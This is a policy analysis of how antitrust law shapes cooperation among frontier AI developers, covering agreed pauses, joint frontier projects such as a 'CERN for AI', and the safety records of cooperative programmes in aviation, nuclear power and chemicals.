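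The United States had comparable thresholds in guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The agencies would generally not challenge a collaboration with a market share of up to 20%, or joint research that faced at least three independent rival efforts. Felstead doubts that these limits would have helped frontier developers. Two developers working together might have met the research test, since several others would have remained outside the project. An industry-wide project could not have met it, even though as many developers as possible should take part in addressing a shared hazard.

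### A common release standard

A standard that models must meet before release affects products directly. A competition authority would ask who wrote it, whether outsiders had a say, whether it measures danger or merely favours the founders' technology, and what happens to a company that refuses to follow it.

Companies have used safety standards as a pretext for excluding rivals. In 1980 US steel producers recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of its model code. They won 394 to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages, which are tripled under antitrust law. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand in 1988.

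Since 2004 the NCRPA has also guaranteed the rule of reason for organisations that develop standards, and Felstead suggests that an independent AI auditor might qualify as one. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests involved and offer appeals. The protection expressly excludes the companies that take part in the organisation. The planned standards authority could therefore gain protection if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic opened it to others, but the protection would not cover the three founders.

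The European Commission's 2023 guidelines favour standards that anyone may help write, that are developed transparently and that nobody has to follow. The last condition conflicts with safety because a voluntary standard does little to restrain a reckless developer. A standards body could reduce the conflict by publishing each model's results and letting customers decide which models to buy. This would carry less legal risk than a promise among members to withhold any model that failed, but it would give less protection to people who are endangered by a model they never bought.

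### An agreed pause

Competition law poses the greatest obstacle to agreements to stop training or releasing models, the measure that Gan's model suggests would reduce risk most. Such an agreement resembles a limit on output, and a court might condemn it without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

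Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to a limit on output, particularly if a product could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests could help developers argue for similar treatment. The comparison is weak because companies can sell AI models without agreeing to pause.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. A company would have to risk years of litigation to test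 this.

Only two of the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe carry little antitrust risk: pausing by individual choice and pausing required by law. Informal government approval is not enough to remove that risk. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme would not have made it legal.

A lawsuit now tests how little companies have to do to make an agreement under competition law. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, four subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California six days after Amodei's September call for pacing. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had backed the call the day he made it. The subscribers argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

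*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs rely on public statements, including Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. They treat this remark as a sign that the companies knew the risk. Public agreement on a goal is weak evidence of an agreement to act. The plaintiffs may have stronger evidence in a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though joint work on safety need not include a promise to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court had not certified a class of subscribers by early October.

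### The missing guidelines

Companies have less official advice on collaborating with competitors than they had a few years ago. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 in December 2024 because they considered them no longer reliable for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public input on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, asked for explicit protection for AI safety work. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Later that year, an American official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates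 Risk*).

Developers can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department will reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. In 2025, Felstead found no legal obstacle to requesting a letter and suggested that developers had not done so because they feared the department would decline to say, which would leave them more exposed than before.

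A favourable letter would not bind state attorneys general or customers, and the department could change its mind. The procedure also often takes months, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. But officials can move faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, the two agencies promised to answer companies' questions about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make a similar promise for urgent AI hazards without a new law.

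### How much cooperation the law has prevented

The best-documented case concerns the copying of models by distillation. Meserole of the FMF told Congress that antitrust concerns had made its members wary of discussing even ways to detect the practice, and that they had not talked at all about countermeasures.

Meserole had a reason to stress the problem, since he was also asking Congress to clarify the law. His explanation is still plausible because members stood to gain commercially from stopping the copying, so rivalry among them would hardly explain their silence. But when a company keeps quiet about a flaw that also affects a rival's model, the cause could be its lawyers' advice or its own interest.

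Most of the other evidence is more general. Anthropic asked for clearer rules in 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar requests. According to the Just Security article, employees of leading developers often say off the record that company lawyers discourage cooperation. Such statements seldom identify a project that lawyers stopped. They may still be true, because companies rarely publish legal advice, but a company that does not want to cooperate can also blame the law. The article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation.

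Developers have also cooperated a good deal without an exemption. The FMF's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. After Amodei asked for a waiver, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. The law has probably slowed some exchanges and narrowed others, but it has not prevented all sharing and joint testing. Its effect on pauses is harder to judge because companies already have strong commercial reasons not to pause.

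### A safe harbour and the risk of collusion

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed one in July 2026 in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Their bill would exempt companies from competition law when they share information or help concerning serious AI dangers, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or loss of human control. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if the companies first notified the Justice Department.

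The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no substantial part of their conduct served another purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the dangers overall.

The Just Security article argues for the bill, which its writers helped shape through the Law Reform Institute. Researchers who find an urgent flaw need to contact their counterparts quickly, and small companies cannot afford a long legal review. Official guidance would not protect anyone from private lawsuits, which is partly why Congress followed the 2014 cybersecurity statement with a law.

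The article also gives an example of how competition discourages caution. The US government has asked developers for 30 days to examine new models before release. A company that offered 90 days on its own would give its rivals a two-month advantage, but if several companies agreed to offer 90 days, they might face an antitrust suit.

Critics fear that companies would use an antitrust exemption to protect their profits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. The Trump administration called a bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, which agencies can change more easily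 than a law. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, which would make private agreements less necessary.

The two halves of the bill deserve different judgements. One half protects companies that exchange information about flaws and test results. These companies would remain free to sell what they like, and the bill expressly denies this protection to price-fixing and market-sharing. Companies would gain little by abusing this half, and it would remove a real source of delay.

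The part on pauses has weaker safeguards. Companies must notify the Justice Department but do not need its approval, and the department must keep the notice secret. The bill sets no time limit on a pause and does not require an independent test of whether the danger exists. The two companies in the opening example could cite a real but minor hazard, hold back their new models for six months and keep charging $20. Their subscribers could sue, but might never learn enough to do so.

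Companies with honest motives might not feel safe either, because they would have to prove the exemption as a defence in court after a customer had sued. Advance approval from an authority would address both problems if it shielded companies from private suits. The authority could require independent evidence of the danger, set an end date for the approval and publish its reasons once disclosure was safe.

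## Proposals for a single joint frontier project

A joint frontier project would move developers' most advanced AI work into one organisation run by several companies or states. A single management could then decide to pause that work, so the developers would no longer need an agreement to do so. In some proposals, the project would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most capable AI systems. Companies could hardly create such a project without government support, because competition authorities can block mergers as well as agreements, and most proposals put governments in charge.

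Many proposals use the name "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European states run near Geneva. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the idea to the American researcher Gary Marcus, who wanted an international collaboration on CERN's scale that shared its results globally. Others have since used the name for quite different projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by whether they aim to share computing power, train frontier models, produce public goods or make AI safer.

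### Four designs

The most modest design is a laboratory that does only safety research. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose one, the AI Safety Project, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and would study frontier models under agreements with the companies that built them. Those companies would continue to compete. They might hesitate to give researchers access to their models, since a researcher could copy one or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest researchers could develop tests through an ordinary API and examine the inner workings of older, less sensitive models.

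Users of a shared computing facility build their own models on machines the facility owns. The operator could see how large each training run was and refuse to host a dangerous one, but the user might then rent machines elsewhere.

A joint developer trains its own models while private competitors train theirs. Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced systems and share them with countries that lack their own. Countries might have to accept stricter safety rules in return for access. *CERN for AI*, by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes a European project with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. It would mainly work to make AI trustworthy, and would pursue several lines of research at once.

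In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international laboratory with no lawful competitors, because only it could train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Member states would require cloud providers to block larger training runs by anyone else. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations, which dozens of models have since passed, so a ban at that level would now cover products in daily use. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as those of 2023, try to make them provably safe, and only then move slowly to stronger ones.

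*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes another exclusive project in more detail. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Unlike MAGIC, the project would first speed up development, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The members could then use their lead to slow down when development became most dangerous.

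Supporters of a joint project usually argue that it would end the AI race, leave fewer sites to guard, bring safety staff together and give one body the power to stop development. The proposed designs differ in how much of this they could achieve.

| Design | Ends the race? | Fewer sites to guard? | Pools safety staff? | Can one body stop frontier work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laboratory | No | No, it adds one | Yes | No |
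| Shared computing facility | No | Only if users give up their own machines | Not necessarily | Only on its own machines |
| Joint developer among others | Only between its members | Only if members close their own projects | Yes | Only its own work |
| Exclusive developer | Yes, where the ban holds | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the ban holds |

### Whether merging ends the race

In Gan's model, a sole developer would choose the same slow pace as developers under a common rule. If only three of four equal developers merged, the race would continue, probably more slowly unless the merged project used its combined chips to speed up.

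China would be the most important outsider to a Western project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that such a project could either ease or intensify the rivalry with China. Combining the West's computing power might give the project a longer lead and therefore more time to pause. But China might combine its own developers in response, or try harder to steal the project's models. If governments had justified the project as a way to beat China, the project's leaders would also find it politically hard to stop.

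In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an exclusive Western project meant to win such a race could provoke it. They add that governments cannot count AI the way they count missiles, so each side would have to guess how far ahead the other was.

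Supporters reply that the project could reward outsiders for not competing. Under Forethought's 2026 proposal, countries that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's models, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that continued would lose AI-related trade. Hausenloy and colleagues would also restrict exports of advanced chips to those countries. These terms might well attract countries without a frontier developer, but they are a much worse bargain for China, which would have to give up a large industry of its own for a small share in a project that the United States controlled.

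A merger would also remove some useful effects of competition. As Forethought pointed out in a 2024 note, rivals have reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Forethought added that teams inside one project may still race each other, and that regulation could slow separate companies without merging them.

### Guarding one site

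If five companies each have a 10% chance of having a frontier model stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 41%. A single project with the same protection would have only a 10% chance, and a government could probably protect it better than a company can protect itself. Since one stolen model may be enough to spread a dangerous ability, this is a good reason to have fewer sites.

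The advantage shrinks if a single project attracts more determined attackers. In this example, it disappears once their extra effort raises the chance of theft above 41%. A thief would also gain more, because one break-in could expose the best model and every member's research. Forethought also notes that a very large project has more staff and buildings to protect, so it could offer attackers as many openings as several smaller ones.

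Hausenloy and colleagues would keep MAGIC's systems off the internet, vet its scientists closely and divide them into groups that know little of each other's work. They cite the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept hidden from the public between 1942 and 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely followed it.

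Secrecy between teams can also make a project less safe, because an engineer who isn't allowed to discuss a model with another team can't warn that team about a fault in it. In 2026, a warning inside OpenAI didn't reach the right people even without such barriers.

To guard against theft, Forethought proposes encrypting the finished model and giving each founding member a part of it, if technically feasible. Nobody could unlock the model without the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). This would help against a thief who broke into one government's store. The data centres would still have to unlock the model to run it, so they would remain a target.

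### Pooling safety staff without losing outside checks

Safety researchers are scarce, and several companies may have them working on the same problem. Ho and colleagues think an international project with a strong reputation, good engineers and access to models could also attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else.

The same paper warns that a separate safety laboratory might draw experts away from the companies that build frontier models. Those companies would then have fewer people able to spot a fault during development, and the researchers would know less about the systems they were trying to make safe. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both the laboratory and a company. A joint developer avoids this problem because its safety staff work where it builds the models.

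Putting everyone under one management can narrow the range of ideas. Suppose six small teams each try a different way to control a powerful model, and each has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 74%. If a manager moves everyone into the two most popular approaches and this raises the chance of each to 35%, the overall chance falls to 58%. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that diverse research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, as an alternative to a single site, though it would be harder to secure.

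A merger would also end cross-evaluation between rivals, who can criticise each other's models because they do not answer to the same managers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an internal audit office and a separate team that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage, in place of outside checks. Staff could raise concerns through a formal channel, with a representative to protect their anonymity, and would have stronger whistleblower protection.

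Such offices can see more than a rival that tests a model through an API. But their staff would depend on the project for their jobs, and few people outside it would know enough to contradict them. A joint project would therefore still need an outside inspector. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that an international auditing body could complement MAGIC.

### Who could stop the project

When several developers work separately, the most optimistic one can decide for everybody. Suppose five developers consider the same dangerous design, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they err independently, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 67%. A single body with equally good judgement would have a 20% chance of building it. The real difference is probably smaller, because developers who use similar tests tend to make the same mistakes, but it still favours a single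 project.

The body must also learn of the danger and be willing to act. The features Hastings-Woodhouse describes are for a project run by the US government, though the paper takes no position on whether the government should create one. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, each time they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for a pause, to give leaders time to prepare.

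Leaders and technical staff could each trigger an emergency pause. The project would have to show that continuing was safe before each new stage of development. A board of technical experts would approve or reject each new training run, and Congress would make its decisions binding.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, which carries critical intelligence to the US president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel would help only if the people receiving the warnings were prepared to stop development. By the time a warning arrived, a government might have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and promised voters that it would win, and no competitor's failed test would embarrass it into being more careful.

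An international project spreads the power to stop development among several governments. In Forethought's proposal, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. But major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of its eight partners. The outline's examples of major decisions are deployment, the release of model weights and the values built into a model. It does not mention larger training runs, although a dangerous model can do harm before anyone deploys it.

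All the founding governments would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. This is a stronger safeguard than a vote, since it works even if the United States breaks the agreement. But a government could threaten to use its switch to win an unrelated concession.

### Concentration of power

A project that could stop everyone's frontier work would also control the world's most powerful technology. Mainly for this reason, Forethought concluded in a 2024 note, with great uncertainty, that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good. With no competitor, the project would have less incentive to sell its best systems to the public. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to detect a model secretly trained to serve a small group, which would make a coup easier.

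*AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on these dangers, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. There are several ideas for keeping the benefits of central control while limiting the project's power. Forethought's 2026 proposal relies on a coalition of democracies whose members would each fear domination by the others and therefore insist on checks. The 2024 note considers letting private companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that the arrangement should be explicitly temporary, so that its founders do not decide the future for everyone else.

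These limits hold only while the members are willing to respect them. Competing companies check one another, but the leaders of a single project could change the rules that restrain them. Splitting the encrypted model among governments is harder to undo. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, which could take them over and train a new model if it disabled the switches first. Forethought's 2026 note tentatively favours an international project, but it also lists concentration of power among the main reasons for doubt.

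### What CERN, ITER and Intelsat show

Rival states have built expensive technology together before. Examples include CERN's particle accelerators, the experimental fusion reactor ITER, which is under construction, and Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's history.

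| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding agreement in force | 1954 | 2007 | 1964 |
| Early members | 12 European states | China, EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, US | US, European states, Canada, Japan, Australia |
| Control | One vote per state | Council of all members, mostly by consensus | Votes by use of the system, with a US majority |
| First major result | World's most powerful accelerator, 1959 | Research due to start in 2034 under the 2024 plan | First satellite in 1965, global coverage in 1969 |
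| Cost | Large Hadron Collider nearly a fifth over budget | From about €5 billion to more than €20 billion | Members earned a return on their investment |

ITER is the main cautionary example of political bargaining and delay. The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed it in 1985, but the members didn't sign the agreement until 2006. They spent about 18 months deadlocked over whether to build it in France or Japan. Japan gave way in return for a fifth of the staff posts (about twice its share of the cost) and European support for a Japanese director-general.

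ITER's members also contribute largely by making parts, so that each country's industry gains experience. Sections of the reactor vessel arrived with edges that did not match the design, which made them harder to weld together. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up the assembly, partly for this reason. The delay was expensive, but the regulator is a useful precedent because it could stop a project that seven powerful members wanted to finish. An AI project would need a host country with an equally independent regulator.

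Intelsat avoided much of this delay. The United States negotiated first with a small group of allies, and two years after Congress authorised the system, it signed interim agreements that postponed the hardest questions. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the network and gave contracts to the suppliers with the best offers. Supporters of a joint AI project can therefore reply that it need not take decades, particularly if it hires companies that already train frontier models.

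The allies accepted American control because they had no comparable technology. The US share of the votes began at 60.1% and could not fall below 50.5%, although important decisions also required some allied votes. In return, the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. With AI, the leading country's advantage might grow during the interim period, leaving it little reason to give up control.

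Intelsat is also the only one of the three that tried to be exclusive. Its interim agreements ruled out separate regional systems, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. Domestic and regional systems, and later fibre-optic cables, then began to compete with it, and its members privatised it in 2001. A ten-year AI monopoly might last through the most dangerous period, but only if competitors could not catch up sooner by copying the project's models.

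CERN has grown to 25 member states, partly because members lose nothing by sharing. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A frontier AI project could not publish everything without helping outsiders build dangerous models. ITER can include China, Russia and the United States because commercial fusion is still far off, whereas AI companies already earn large revenues and armies want their products.

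None of the three projects had to manage a hazard like loss of control over AI. The closest case is the fear that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole. Five physicists, four of them at CERN, reviewed the question in 2008, and a committee of outside scientists examined their report. The physicists could point to cosmic rays, which had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. AI developers have no comparable evidence about systems that nobody has built.

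### Official moves in 2026

European governments came closest to a joint frontier project. On 2 December, seven countries launched EFAI, a non-profit research laboratory, at a summit in Paris. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the private partners promised €800 million over five years and that governments will contribute computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it the European Future AI Lab and reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

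EFAI is a joint developer, but it would leave the leading developers separate and add another competitor if it reached the frontier. Its purpose is to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers, and the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), presents it as a step towards "sovereign" AI research. EFAI seems unlikely to reach the frontier at its present size. Its private funding is €160 million a year, while the International Center for Future Generations thought a competitive European project would need at least €10 billion a year. Public computing time narrows the gap by an unknown amount.

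The EU is also paying for shared computing. In July it invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). If Europe's developers come to depend on them, the centres' operators could require safety tests before a large training run.

Governments have shown more interest in supervising frontier developers than in replacing them. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could inspect competing companies now, and an exclusive project would later need a similar one to find anyone training models illegally.

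## Safety outcomes in industries where rivals cooperate

Almost nobody has studied whether cooperation between AI developers prevents accidents. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies have cooperated on safety for decades, and researchers have counted their accidents, shutdowns and emissions. Other companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks and online child abuse, much as the members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks. Accidents fell steeply in aviation and nuclear power, but nearly every company in those industries took part, so there is no comparison group. In the chemical industry, where many companies were outside the safety programme, the results are mixed.

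### Airlines and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. In 1997 airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet that goal. Robert Matthews, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analyst who took part, described the team's methods in AeroSafety World (2007).

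CAST began with the types of accident that killed the most people: crews flying working aircraft into the ground, accidents during approach and landing, and losses of control in flight. For the first type, a team of analysts took ten investigation reports and reconstructed the sequence of events in each. They listed what people had done wrong or failed to do at every step, then looked for measures that might have interrupted the sequence. This gave 106 possible measures, each with a score for effectiveness. Another team removed those that were too expensive, too slow or impractical and wrote a plan for the rest, stating who would do what, by when and at what cost.

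Each member organisation of CAST sent a senior official who could commit the organisation to action. Members could speak in confidence, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. By October 2007, CAST had adopted 65 safety projects and completed 40 of them.

CAST estimated that its work had removed 73% of the risk of death by the end of the government's 2007 financial year. The estimate came from a model in which analysts weighted every past accident by severity, estimated the chance that each project would have prevented it, and tracked how far airlines had carried out the projects. For example, if a warning device would have had an 80% chance of preventing a crash, and 90% of aircraft now carry it, the method counts 72% of that crash's weight as removed. If analysts overestimate how well the device works, the calculated reduction in risk will be too large.

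The accident record suggests the same conclusion, however. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. CAST's share of this reduction is harder to determine. An FAA summary of lessons for road safety, published by NHTSA (2016), the US road-safety agency, credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". CAST also started after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely anyway.

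Comparing airlines that adopted CAST's measures with airlines that did not would help show whether the measures worked, but this is difficult because CAST included almost the whole US industry and promoted its measures in China, South Korea and Latin America. Turbulence accidents offer slight evidence that the measures helped, since such accidents seem to have declined after CAST started its turbulence projects in 2003, later than most of its other projects.

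Members had a financial reason to cooperate. CAST put the cost of its plan at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from avoided accidents at more than $670 million a year. These are CAST's own estimates, but the plan would have paid for itself even if the true savings were a tenth as large.

As fatal accidents became rarer, CAST began studying incidents that had hurt nobody. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS), which began in 2007, pools flight data and voluntary staff reports from many airlines for this purpose. One airline might blame the pilot for a badly judged landing, but the pooled records could show that crews from six airlines had struggled with the same approach. ASIAS started too late to explain much of the fall in risk by 2008.

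Companies volunteer safety information, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified. They may watch an airline more closely if it has not.

### Nuclear operators and their peer ratings

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They feared that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes INPO's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

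INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant and give it a numerical rating. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the industry's collective insurer considers this rating when it sets the plant's premium, so bad practice costs money before it causes an accident. INPO also puts pressure on the managers of companies whose plants are rated poorly. During its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had solved particular safety problems.

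INPO's board consists of executives from the companies it inspects, and the founders of the planned AI standards authority might likewise run that body. An advisory council, mostly from outside the industry, meets periodically to review INPO's work, according to a description hosted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC is a stronger check. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

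Meltdowns are too rare to show whether this cooperation works, so researchers look at events that could lead to one. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studies unplanned outages. Most of these begin with a "scram", a sudden reactor shutdown that puts extreme stress on equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. Automatic scrams fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985 and a nearly tenfold drop by 2007. Workers' exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level.

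With hundreds of shutdowns a year at the start, chance cannot explain a decline of this size. But INPO was only one of several changes after Three Mile Island:

- Regulation became much stricter. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment because it caused a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of the NRC's safety regulation.
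- The industry lost political protection. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds evidence that plants became safer once the favourable arrangements that the industry had enjoyed since the 1950s came apart.
- Engineers adopted better methods. From 1988 the NRC required plants to carry out probabilistic risk assessments, and UCLA Anderson Review describes research that found a safety benefit from them.
- Operators modified their plants and improved maintenance and training. PNNL, a US national laboratory, considers the industry's improvement programme only "partly due" to INPO.

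People in the industry also credit its safety record to more than one cause. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) lists the operators' own safety culture, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its focus on the largest risks, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's representative gives most of the credit to the operators' staff.

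Every US nuclear operator belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so researchers cannot compare members with outsiders. They also cannot test whether plants improved faster after a bad rating than their earlier trend would predict, because INPO keeps its ratings confidential. The case for INPO therefore rests mainly on its methods, which gave operators a financial reason to improve and had a regulator's backing. William Reilly, who co-chaired the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called INPO a great success as a complement to government regulation but said it was not a substitute.

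### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began with much weaker methods. Public confidence in the industry had fallen sharply after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The association had about 180 member companies by the late 1990s.

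The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. One of its board members described this approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

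King and Lenox tested the results with emissions data that US law requires plants to report. They added up each company's releases of 264 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared members with non-members of similar size and activity. The companies that joined had been dirtier than others in their sectors. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison.

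Members might have improved slowly because of some lasting trait, such as older factories, so King and Lenox also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. In this comparison, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction. King and Lenox conclude with some confidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but are more cautious about whether it slowed improvement.

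Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half during the study period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept to their old pace. The association could truthfully have announced that its members were much cleaner than before, and readers without figures for non-members would probably have credited Responsible Care. The programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies that had not joined, in which case comparing the two groups understates its benefit.

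When a chemical company has an accident, its rivals suffer too, because investors, customers and regulators start to doubt them. Barnett and King found that this harm to rivals grew after the industry's crisis and shrank once Responsible Care existed. A programme can thus protect an industry's reputation without making its members measurably cleaner. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can work on changing how the public sees a problem instead of fixing it.

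Accidents may have responded differently from pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or sent three to hospital. Their published results cover 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because companies chose whether to join, the economists looked for something that affected that choice but had no separate effect on accidents, and used the pressure each company faced from pollution regulators.

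By this method, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66. The larger estimate is too high if pressure from pollution regulators also led companies to run safer plants. Even the smaller one implies savings of about $180 million a year.

Yet when the same economists used a similar approach to study pollution, they found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. One possible explanation for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own factory and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. Companies may have learned from one another how to prevent losses they would bear themselves, and done less to prevent harm to others.

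After the early criticism, the association introduced outside certification and a way to discipline members, and King became more hopeful. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that participants had become more likely to run management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

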